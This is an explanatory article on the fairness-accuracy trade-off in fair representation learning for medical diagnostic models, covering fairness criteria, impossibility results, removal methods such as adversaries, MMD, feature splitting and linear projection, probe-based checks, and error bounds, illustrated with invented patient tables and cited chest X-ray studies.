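# The fairness-accuracy trade-off in fair representation learning for diagnostic models, and how to judge a small accuracy loss

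## What do fairness and accuracy mean for a diagnostic model?

A diagnostic model is a computer program that estimates, from a scan, a signal or a medical record, whether a patient has a disease. Developers usually build one by standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They feed a neural network many past cases with known diagnoses and adjust it to make its average error as low as possible. Average error doesn't show which patients the errors affect, and researchers have repeatedly found models that make more mistakes for one sex, age band or racial group than for another. One response, fair representation learning, changes the training so that the model's internal features carry as little information as possible about a sensitive attribute (a patient characteristic such as sex, age, race or skin type) while keeping what predicts the disease. This can narrow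 the differences between groups, but it can also make the model worse at finding disease, and much of the dispute is about how large a loss is acceptable and for what gain. "Accurate" and "fair" each have several meanings, some of which conflict, so the dispute needs definitions.

### From an X-ray to a decision

A hospital might use a classifier to look for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays. A neural network turns each image into a representation, which is a list of numbers. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) examined three networks whose representations contain 512 or 768 numbers. A simple final layer combines those numbers into a risk score, and the software flags every image whose score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, for instance so that a radiologist reads it sooner. The final layer can use any information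 the representation contains about the patient's sex or race, which is why fair representation learning works on the representation.

Suppose the classifier gives each of 200 invented patients one of only two scores, 60% or 10%, and the threshold lies at 50%.

| | Flagged (score 60%) | Not flagged (score 10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Healthy | 32 | 108 | 140 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of sick patients that the model flags (48 of 60, or 80%). The false negative rate is the share it misses (12 of 60, or 20%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients that the model does not flag (108 of 140, or 77%), and the false positive rate is the remaining 23%. Accuracy is the share of all patients that the model classifies correctly (156 of 200, or 78%), which is only 8 percentage points above the 70% that a program would reach by never flagging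 anyone. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 79% for the model and would be 50% for that program.

The rarer a disease is, the larger the share of cases a model can miss and still have high accuracy. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a classifier for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) that was right on 91% of X-rays from patients aged up to 60 but found only 51% of the enlarged hearts among them.

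Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed only a model's thresholds for rare findings, not its scores. On 78,946 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, the model then missed 74 of every 100 rare findings instead of 87. It also raised roughly three times as many flags for rare findings, 19 per 100 examinations instead of 6.

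Because thresholds can be changed, researchers often prefer a measure that doesn't depend on one, such as the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC in the invented table is 0.79.

A model can rank patients well even if its scores are wrong as probabilities. The scores of a calibrated model match how often patients are sick, so about 60% of patients with a score of 60% should be sick. Here, 48 of the 80 patients with that score are sick, as are 12 of the 120 patients with a score of 10%, so the model is exactly calibrated.

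### Comparing two groups

Now split the same 200 patients into two groups of 100. Disease is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | A, sick | A, healthy | B, sick | B, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 60%) | 36 | 24 | 12 | 8 |
| Not flagged (score 10%) | 4 | 36 | 8 | 72 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Each way of comparing the groups gives a different verdict on the model.

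| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Share sick among patients scored 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Share sick among patients scored 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 84% | 12 points |

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of patients in every group. The model fails this criterion by 40 points, but group A has twice as much disease, so it is hard to see why the model should pass. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *Fairness in Medical Image Analysis and Healthcare* and consider the criterion unreasonable for most medical tasks.

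Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. These rates are calculated separately for sick and healthy patients, so a model can meet this standard even when disease rates differ between groups. The model misses 10% of sick patients in group A and 40% in group B, a fairness gap of 30 points in the false negative rate. It also raises false alarms for 40% of healthy patients in group A and 10% in group B. Many studies of X-ray models compare only missed cases, on the grounds that a missed disease does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

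Calibration by group asks that a score mean the same thing whoever receives it. Here the model is faultless.

Worst-group performance measures only how well the model does for the group that fares worst. Worst-group sensitivity is 60%, in group B, but group A has the lowest accuracy. The advantage of this criterion is that developers cannot improve it by levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by making results worse for the better-served group. If the software ignored a random third of the flags on sick patients in group A, sensitivity there would fall from 90% to 60%. This would close the gap in missed cases without helping anyone in group B, and worst-group sensitivity would stay at 60%. Xu and colleagues note a weakness, which is that developers in practice apply the criterion by picking the best of the models they have trained, so the result depends on which models they tried.

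Some definitions of fairness instead require that similar individuals get similar results, or that a patient's result would have been the same if the patient had belonged to another group. But definitions that compare groups are the most common in medical imaging.

### Why the criteria conflict

When disease rates differ between groups, a model generally cannot satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration by group together, as the table shows. Suppose engineers rebuild the classifier to satisfy equalized odds, so that it finds 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy in both groups. In group A it flags 32 sick and 12 healthy patients, so a flagged patient has a 73% chance of being sick. In group B it flags 16 sick and 16 healthy patients, so the chance is 50%. Calibration by group therefore fails, and a doctor who knew this would have reason to treat flagged patients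 in the two groups differently. Demographic parity also fails, since the model flags 44 patients in group A and 32 in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for calibration and balanced errors. They measure errors by average scores: sick patients should receive the same average score in each group, and so should healthy patients. The core of the argument is short. Let p be the share of a group that is sick, y the average score of its sick members and x the average score of its healthy members. If the scores are calibrated, the group's overall average score must equal p, so

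p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which rearranges to p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, and so p must be the same. The only exception is a model that gives every sick patient 100% and every healthy patient 0%, which makes the fraction undefined. Calibration and balanced errors can therefore both hold only when the groups have equal disease rates or the model makes no errors. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the criteria can hold approximately only when the disease rates are nearly equal or the model is nearly perfect.

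Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration and with equal error rates when disease rates differ between groups. Calibrated scores average 40% in group A and 20% in group B, so the average scores cannot match. If error rates are equal, the model flags the same share of each group only when it flags healthy people as often as sick people, which makes it useless. A developer has to decide which criterion matters for the intended use.

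### Why anyone wants group information removed

The case for removal rests heavily on the finding that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists had generally thought impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, including at hospitals whose images the networks had not trained on. Obvious explanations did not account for this, since body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

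The finding does not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that AI could accurately predict age and sex from heart ultrasound videos, but not race, and that any success in predicting race came from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

Later work on chest X-rays has confirmed that newer models also encode demographic information, including models that nobody trained to predict race. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on X-rays and their written reports. They fitted a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover the sensitive attribute from the representation, and it reached an AUC of 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for age and 0.78 for race. Three radiologists given the same 480 images did little better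 than guessing on race. In November 2026, Askari and Golnari reported that a simple linear classifier could recover demographic information from the X-ray representations they studied.

A representation can hold information that the last layer never uses, so these results alone do not show unfairness. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that models whose representations held more information about age also had larger gaps between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 on one task. This is consistent with models using demographic cues as shortcuts, though a correlation cannot prove it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) casts doubt on this explanation, citing evidence that models trained for a single disease hold about as much racial information as a network trained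 on ordinary photographs.

The other motive is evidence of harm. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a standard network on each of three public X-ray collections and on all three pooled, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The models did well overall, with average AUCs between 0.81 and 0.86. The researchers then measured underdiagnosis, which is how often a model labelled a patient with a disease "no finding". In the Boston collection this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often more frequent still for patients with two of these characteristics, such as Hispanic women. The models also wrongly labelled healthy patients in these groups as ill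 less often, so general noise does not explain the pattern. In the smallest collection, men and patients over 80 were underdiagnosed most often, possibly because it had few test images from patients that old.

The criteria conflicted in the same study. The models missed disease more often in younger patients than in older ones, but a "no finding" label was still more likely to be correct for younger patients because disease was less common among them.

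*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review from October 2026, reports that such differences have been documented repeatedly in the two largest US collections. The newest large test, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), changes how to interpret them. It compared racial groups within each of two hospitals using 117 chest X-ray models. No model showed a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, but false positive rates at the shared threshold did differ. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 disease-free X-rays at one hospital and 6 at the other. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically found 50 of 100 findings in Hispanic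 patients, with 13 false alarms per 100, and 70 of 100 findings in White patients, with 28 false alarms per 100.

The invented table shows this pattern, since both groups have an AUC of 0.75 but different error rates at the single threshold. If this is the usual pattern for race, a hospital might do better to check its thresholds before retraining any model. However, the racial groups were small enough that the test could have missed a moderate difference in AUC. For age, the AUC itself differed between groups in 64 of the 117 models.

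### What a trade-off looks like

Researchers usually show the trade-off as a scatter plot with one point for each trained model, accuracy on one axis and a fairness gap on the other. Four invented models are enough to illustrate it.

| Model | AUC | Gap in false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.86 | 20 points |
| Q | 0.85 | 8 points |
| R | 0.80 | 3 points |
| S | 0.83 | 12 points |

Q is both more accurate and fairer than S, so nobody should choose S. P, Q and R form the Pareto front, the set of models where improving either fairness or accuracy makes the other worse. The trade-off is the rate at which accuracy falls as fairness improves along that front. Going from P to Q lowers AUC by 0.01 and narrows the gap by 12 points, which many people would accept. Going from Q to R lowers AUC by five times as much and narrows the gap by 5 points.

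In a 2024 study, Yang and colleagues drew such fronts from a grid of 3,456 models trained on the Boston collection. For cardiomegaly, standard training left a 20-point gap in the false negative rate between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several alternatives, including methods that remove group information from the representation, closed the gap at a similar AUC. So on X-rays from the same source as the training data, a small loss in AUC brought a large gain in fairness.

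But a front shows only the quantities on its axes. When Yang and colleagues checked other measures for the "no finding" label, the models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups, as expected from the impossibility result. These models also had worse average precision, which measures how well flags pick out true cases. A developer who looked only at AUC and the error gap would have missed both problems.

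## How do training methods remove group information?

Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the inputs does not remove group information, because other inputs also carry it. In a table of records, a postcode can indicate ethnicity, and an X-ray has no column for sex or race to delete. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposed learning a new description of each person that leaves out information that identifies their group and keeps as much other information as possible.

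Zemel and colleagues' method works on tables such as bank customers' credit records. It learns a set of prototypes, or typical cases, and replaces each person's data with their probabilities of belonging to each prototype, which are higher for closer ones. For fairness, each prototype should have the same average probability in both groups. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so equal averages also give the two groups the same average score, which is a form of demographic parity. Zemel and colleagues intended an impartial body to build the representation and companies to then train any classifier they liked on it.

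### The objective and its weight

The training of that method minimises a weighted sum of three things: the difference between the groups' average probabilities, the error in reconstructing the original data, and the prediction error. Most later methods use neural networks and only two terms:

total loss = disease loss + λ × group penalty

The disease loss is the usual prediction error. The group penalty grows with the amount of group information in the representation. The developer chooses the penalty's weight, λ, before training, and λ = 0 gives standard training. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) writes the same trade-off as (1 − γ) × classification loss + γ × fairness loss, with γ between 0 and 1.

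The weight λ sets how much the group penalty counts relative to the disease loss. Suppose a small change to one of the network's parameters would lower the disease loss by 3 units and raise the group penalty by 4. With λ = 0.5, the total changes by −3 + 2 = −1, so training makes the change. With λ = 1, it changes by −3 + 4 = +1, so training doesn't make the change, even though it would have helped the model detect disease. Developers usually train a series of models with different weights, and each model gives one point on a trade-off plot.

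Penalty weights can't be compared across methods because each penalty has its own units. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a weight of 25 cut the AUC of a linear probe for the sensitive attribute from 0.746 to 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The same weight in another method could have almost no effect or make the model useless.

In theory, the ideal penalty is the mutual information between the representation and the group, which is zero only when the two are statistically independent. Nobody can compute it reliably for a representation of several hundred numbers, so each family of methods uses a substitute.

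### Adversaries and gradient reversal

Adversarial methods measure group information by how well a second classifier, the adversary, can predict the group from the representation. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, give the standard form:

minimise over encoder and disease classifier, maximise over adversary: disease loss − λ × adversary's loss

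For each batch of images, one part of the network, the encoder, turns the images into representations. From these, the disease classifier predicts the diagnosis and the adversary predicts the group. Training adjusts the adversary to lower its error. Before reaching the encoder, the adversary's gradient (the direction in which to adjust each parameter) passes through a reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ. This adjusts the encoder to make the adversary worse, while the disease loss adjusts it to improve diagnosis. Ideally, by the end of training, the adversary predicts the group no better than chance.

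An adversary that can only guess a patient's group may be weak. The encoder can satisfy the objective by storing group information in a form that this adversary cannot read. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes removal by trained adversaries as often incomplete and the training as sometimes unstable.

### Matching the groups' distributions

A developer can also directly measure how far apart the two groups' features are. Comparing only the averages would miss many differences. Suppose a feature equals 0 for half of group A and 2 for the other half, and always equals 1 in group B. The average is 1 in both groups, but every patient's group can be identified from the feature.

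Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects this difference by comparing pairs of patients. It needs a similarity function such as k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2), which equals 1 for identical values and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

In the example this gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. With a similarity function of this kind, the result is 0 only when the two groups have exactly the same distribution. Training adds the MMD of each batch to the loss, so it needs no adversary. The estimate gets noisy when a batch contains only a few patients from a small group.

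Normalizing flows are another way to match distributions. A normalizing flow is a network made only of reversible steps, which lets a developer calculate exactly how probable each output is. But a reversible network cannot lose information, so the fair flow that Cerrato and colleagues tested uses two flows. The first concentrates the group information in a single number, which the method sets to zero before the second flow processes the rest. Some other fair flows require the patient's group as an input when the model is in use.

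### Splitting the features

Splitting methods, which papers often call disentanglement, put the group information in one part of the representation and give the classifier only the other part. In the simplest version, the network has one set of disease features and one set of demographic features, and the penalty is the sum of the squared correlations between the two sets. A feature can have zero correlation with the group and still depend on it, as the feature with values 0, 1 and 2 does.

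Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FairSplit*, use a stronger measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It takes two tables, one of how similar each pair of patients' features are and one of whether the pair share a group, and measures whether the tables are related. Their loss pushes HSIC down for the features that the classifier uses and up for the features it never receives. A mask decides which feature goes where:

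mask value = variation within groups / (variation within diagnoses + variation within groups)

A feature that varies by 2 units among patients with the same diagnosis and by 6 within the same group scores 6/8 = 0.75. It tracks the diagnosis more closely than the group, and it stays in the classifier's input because its score is above 0.5. A feature with those numbers reversed scores 0.25 and is removed. When Shkabrii and colleagues dropped the HSIC penalty on the classifier's features, the fairness gains disappeared on both image datasets they checked, so splitting the features by score does little for fairness on its own. They tested on face photographs and tables of personal data, not medical images.

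Medical versions use the same approach. *DFCA* (2025) separates disease features from skin-tone features in skin photographs, and trains the network to represent images of the same disease similarly whatever the skin tone. The features are hard to separate cleanly because a lesion's colour depends on both the disease and the skin tone. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) applies decorrelation inside a single encoder. *FairNVT* (2026) uses separate task and sensitive pathways and adds random noise to the sensitive one.

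### Projecting out a direction

Linear projection is the only family of methods that needs no further training of the network. It takes the finished representations and removes the directions in which the groups differ on average. *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the condition the projection must meet for features from brain scans. Full independence from the sensitive attribute would be the stronger requirement, but there may be no projection that satisfies it, so the paper requires zero covariance between the attribute and every linear score.

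Let x be a patient's representation, and let s be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, with average s̄. A linear score is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. Its covariance with the group is zero when, summing over all patients,

Σ (s − s̄)(w·x + b) = 0.

The constant b drops out because the differences s − s̄ add up to zero. What remains is w·v = 0, where

v = Σ (s − s̄) x.

A score is uncorrelated with the group exactly when its weights are at right angles to v. The vector v is a constant multiple of the difference between the two groups' average representations, so the projection only has to remove the direction from one group's average to the other's.

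We can see this with two features and the same 200 invented patients as before, with 40 sick in group A and 20 in group B. The first feature is 5 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones. The second is 1 in group A and 0 in group B.

| Patients | Number | Features | First feature minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sick | 40 | (5, 1) | 4 |
| A, healthy | 60 | (0, 1) | −1 |
| B, sick | 20 | (5, 0) | 5 |
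| B, healthy | 80 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Average of A | | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Average of B | | (1, 0) | 1 |

The averages differ by (1, 1), so the projection removes that direction. Only the perpendicular direction, (1, −1), remains, which is the first feature minus the second. Its average is 1 in both groups, as expected from the derivation. The removed direction combines demographic information and the disease feature in equal parts, because group A has more disease and therefore a higher average on the disease feature too.

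LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the most common refinement. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

x′ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and P projects onto the group direction after rescaling. For an attribute with two values, LEACE discards the same direction as the plain projection but moves the representations as little as possible on average. The guarantee covers only the patients used to calculate μ, Σ and P. In new patients the group averages can differ slightly, and the gap is larger when the representation has many features and the fitting sample is small.

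### A complete loss function: Stride-Net

Published systems often combine families. Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026), in *Stride-Net*, train a chest X-ray model with this loss:

L = L_c + α L_GOT + β L_s − γ L_conf

The encoder cuts the X-ray into small patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. A language model trained on biomedical text represents the disease labels the same way. A learned mask then keeps the patches that best match the labels, and the disease classifier uses only those.

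- L_c is the disease loss.
- L_GOT (group-optimal transport) is a weighted sum of two parts. One is the cost of moving the patch descriptions onto the label descriptions, which is low when they agree. The other penalises differences between demographic groups in this matching. The best balance put a weight of 0.8 on the setting that governs the two parts.
- L_s is the error of a classifier that training adjusts to predict race or gender from the selected patches.
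- L_conf is the error of an adversary with the same task. Its minus sign corresponds to the reversed gradient, so the encoder gains when the adversary does badly.

As written, the L_s term works against the adversary because it rewards the encoder for making the group easier to predict. Rashid and colleagues do not say whether they stop its gradient before it reaches the encoder. If the gradient does reach the encoder, the net effect depends on the balance between β and γ.

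They tested the parts on the "no finding" label in the Boston collection, comparing racial groups. Their fairness measure divides the lowest group true positive rate by the highest, so 1 means all groups have the same rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Lowest / highest true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.2% | 0.767 |
| With L_GOT | 78.4% | 0.779 |
| Full Stride-Net | 80.5% | 0.870 |

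Most of the gain came in the last step, which added the patch mask and the adversary together, so the comparison does not show which one was responsible. The ratio of the lowest to the highest group accuracy got slightly worse, falling from 0.943 to 0.922. The true positive rates became more equal, but Rashid and colleagues report no probe of the final representation, so it is unknown how much information about race the model lost.

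### Marginal or class-conditional removal

Each family of methods has two versions, which differ in the patients they compare. Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among patients with the same diagnosis.

| Family | Marginal version | Class-conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | One adversary for all patients | One adversary for the sick, another for the healthy |
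| Matching | MMD between the groups | MMD between the groups among the sick, plus the same among the healthy |
| Splitting | Penalise any dependence on the group | Penalise dependence among patients with the same diagnosis |
| Projection | Remove the difference between the groups' averages | Remove that difference among the sick, and among the healthy |

The choice between marginal and class-conditional invariance determines which fairness criterion the model can meet. Marginal invariance leads to demographic parity, because when the representation has the same distribution in both groups, any rule for flagging patients flags the same share of each. Class-conditional invariance leads to equalized odds, because the distributions match among the sick and among the healthy, so the shares flagged are equal within each class. Zhao and colleagues proved that equalized odds holds for any classifier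 built on a class-conditionally invariant representation, and trained two adversaries to approximate that invariance.

In the invented example, a class-conditional projection removes only the second feature, the only one that differs between patients with the same diagnosis. The first feature remains 5 for every sick patient and 0 for every healthy one. Its average is then 2 in group A and 1 in group B, and the averages differ only because group A has more disease. The marginal projection made the averages equal, but it did so by giving healthy patients a score of −1 in group A and 0 in group B.

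He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general for linear methods. When the disease and the attribute are associated, no representation that keeps a linear disease signal can satisfy both the marginal and class-conditional conditions. Class-conditional removal is usually the better fit for diagnosis, because demographic parity is hard to defend for diseases that are truly more common in one group. Stride-Net's adversary uses the marginal condition. The class-conditional version needs the diagnosis only during training, but it also needs enough patients in each combination of diagnosis and attribute. He and colleagues required at least 50, which is hard to reach for a rare disease in a small minority.

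### Checking the result with probes

To check how much group information remains, researchers freeze the encoder, train a probe on its representations and test the probe on patients it has not seen. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, concluded that the adversary's score from training "cannot be trusted" and that developers must verify removal with a separately trained classifier. The encoder has adapted to its own adversary, so a new classifier can find information that the adversary missed. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes the same failure in models that estimate age, and links it to adversaries with too little capacity and to attributes that correlate with the prediction target.

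The choice of probe matters just as much. In the invented example, the marginal projection leaves each patient in group A with a value of 4 or −1 and each patient in group B with 5 or 0. A linear probe can only treat higher values as pointing to one group, so it learns nothing here because the group averages are equal. A small neural network can learn that −1 and 4 mean group A, and so identify every patient's group. After LEACE, a linear probe fitted and tested on the same patients as the eraser must score exactly 0.5, as He and colleagues point out. Because that score is guaranteed by construction, it isn't evidence that the group information is gone.

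The gap between probes is large in real representations too. In a FairSplit experiment on predicting wavy hair from photographs, a linear probe recovered gender from the classifier's features with a balanced accuracy of 64%, while a small neural network reached 95%. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) found a similar pattern in X-ray models that nobody had tried to make fair. Linear probes could not predict race from some of them, and a nearest-neighbour method did little better than guessing on almost all of them, but a small neural network could predict it. Even if a strong probe fails, a different one may succeed. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) cites work on language models in which protection against one type of nonlinear probe failed against others.

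Running a probe on all patients together can also mislead. A study by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the sensitive attribute, since a tube reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can therefore predict the tube with an AUC of about 0.89, and no useful diagnostic model can prevent that. After LEACE, the representation still contained information about which images had a tube among those with the same diagnosis, even though a probe run on all images without access to the diagnosis scored below 0.89. A sound check therefore runs the probe separately on patients with and without the diagnosis.

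### How much information remains

Cerrato and colleagues ran the largest test, training about 225,000 models and running 110,000 automated searches for the best probe. They tested eight methods on six tables of personal data, such as census and credit records, and raised γ in steps from 0 to 1. At high values of γ, the probes did no better than guessing on methods that add randomness or round their features to a few values. They did much better than guessing, at many or all settings, on four methods that do neither: gradient reversal, an MMD method, the fair flow, and a standard implementation of the 2013 prototype method.

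A theorem shows that if no layer of a network ever turns two different inputs into the same output, the representation still determines the input, and so keeps everything the input reveals about the group. Penalties can then make this information harder to extract, but they cannot destroy it. The theorem also assumes unlimited numerical precision, and it doesn't cover layers that aren't one-to-one, such as a projection that deletes a direction or the common ReLU layer, which turns all negative values into zero. In a separate test, gradient reversal with ReLU layers did not consistently remove the information either.

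FairNVT's noise became less effective when an attacker could average many noisy copies of the same patient's features. A newer method, Obliviator, guards specifically against nonlinear probes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, show that this protection removes some useful information too, but less when the original model already separates useful information from group information well.

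Later comparisons support Cerrato and colleagues. On a census dataset, Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict gender from the representations produced by FairSplit, seven other fairness methods and standard training. Its balanced accuracy was between 78.5% and 80.6% in every case, including 79.1% for standard training. By this test, none of the fairness methods had removed a noticeable amount of gender information.

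Their decisions could still become fairer, because a model's final layer may be unable to use information that a stronger probe can read. On a task that predicts whether a face is attractive, FairSplit cut the difference between men and women in the share of positive predictions from 53 to 18 percentage points with a linear final layer, and from 54 to 23 with a nonlinear one. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that some decisions may be fairer because the classifier is less accurate. When the group correlates with the outcome, a classifier that predicts the outcome poorly will also treat the groups more alike.

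Incomplete removal of group information matters most when other developers will reuse the representations. A hospital that deploys one fixed model with a linear final layer can measure that model's error rates directly, but if it shares the representations, it cannot know what other developers' classifiers will extract from them.

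## Why can removing group information lower accuracy?

When a disease is more common in one group, the diagnosis carries information about the group. Suppose 30% of patients in group A and 10% in group B are sick, and the groups are equally large. Someone who sees only the diagnoses and guesses A for every sick patient and B for every healthy one is right about 60% of the time. A representation that lets a model diagnose everyone correctly has to reveal at least this much about the group. A method that removes all group information therefore has to remove some disease information.

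The problem gets worse as a model reports more findings. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, simulated two groups whose rates of each disease differed at random. As the number of diseases increased, the diagnoses alone predicted a patient's group more accurately.

### A floor under the total error

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) quantifies the conflict between fairness and accuracy. The proof has three steps, starting from marginal invariance.

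1. Marginal invariance gives demographic parity, so the model flags the same share of patients, q, in each group.
2. In any group, the share flagged equals the share who are sick (p), minus the sick patients whom the model misses, plus the healthy patients whom it flags. The flagged share can therefore differ from p by at most the group's error rate e, so e ≥ |p − q|.
3. Adding the two groups gives e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − q| + |p_B − q| ≥ |p_A − p_B|, because a detour through q is never shorter than the direct distance from p_A to p_B.

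The two groups' error rates therefore sum to at least the difference in their disease rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. If the disease rates are 30% and 10%, the error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, and at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. This limit holds for any training method, network or amount of data.

Even a model that ranks patients perfectly hits the floor:

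| Share flagged in both groups | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% (missed cases) | 0% | 20 points |
| 20% | 10% (missed cases) | 10% (false alarms) | 20 points |
| 30% | 0% | 20% (false alarms) | 20 points |

The model misses cases in the group with more disease and gives false alarms in the group with less. In the middle row, it misses a third of the sick patients in group A and none in group B, so demographic parity has created a 33-point gap in sensitivity that the model could have avoided.

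If sick patients look alike in both groups, and healthy patients do too, a network that ignores group membership will flag a larger share of group A because more of that group is sick. The network can equalise the shares only by responding to group features and treating similar patients differently. Petersen and colleagues argue more generally that marginal invariance, which is meant to prevent unequal treatment, may require it.

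Zhao and Gordon (2022) later extended the work in a journal paper of the same title. When an attribute has more than two groups, as race often does, the floor has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it efficiently.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound sets a minimum for the total error, not for the error that fairness adds. A model whose error is already above that floor may lose no accuracy by satisfying demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows this. They predicted from US census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. This was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, so the floor is 19.7 points. They then trained networks with an adversary, varying how heavily the adversary was weighted.

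| Adversary's weight | Sum of the two error rates | Gap in share predicted positive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

The error from standard training was already well above the floor. At a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the gap and added 2 points of error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 6.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 more. The bound can't explain that last increase in error, since the model with a weight of 5 had come almost as close to parity without it.

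A model whose total error is already above the floor can still lose accuracy when it is made to reach parity, and the floor alone does not determine how much accuracy or sensitivity it loses. In the earlier example of 200 invented patients, 40% of group A and 20% of group B were sick, so the floor is 20 points. The model misclassified 28% of group A and 16% of group B, a total of 44 points. Using the model's scores, the best way to reach parity is to flag 20% of each group, which means dropping 40 of the 60 flags in group A. The total error rises to 52 points, and sensitivity in group A falls from 90% to 30%.

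Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) distinguish two trade-offs in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*. The first depends only on how the labels and groups are related, and no algorithm can beat it. The second also depends on how much the available inputs reveal about the label, so it is never better than the first. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error is of the first kind, while a hospital with a fixed set of X-rays faces the second. When Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated both from data, most of the fair representation methods they tested fell well short of even the second. Some of the accuracy loss from these methods is therefore unnecessary for fairness.

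The floor also drops when parity is only approximate. The groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in disease rates minus the remaining gap between the shares of each group flagged. If the disease rates are 30% and 10%, and the share flagged is still 15 percentage points higher in group A than in group B, the floor is 5 points. This lower floor usually applies, because training rarely removes all group information.

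The bound is almost uninformative for rare diseases. If 2% of one group and 1% of the other are sick, demographic parity requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 1 point. A program that never flags anyone satisfies demographic parity exactly, and its error rates sum to only 3 points, yet it finds no disease. The bound also doesn't account for group sizes, as Zhao and Gordon note. If group B makes up 5% of patients and the model makes no errors on group A, group B can have a 20% error rate while the overall error rate is only 1%.

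### Matching patients with the same diagnosis

Class-conditional invariance avoids the floor on total error because it compares sick patients with sick patients and healthy patients with healthy patients, so a perfect model satisfies it. Zhao and colleagues proved that under this condition the difference between groups in the share of patients flagged never exceeds the difference in their disease rates, and the lower bound on total error falls to zero. Low error is then possible, but the model still has to be good at recognising the disease.

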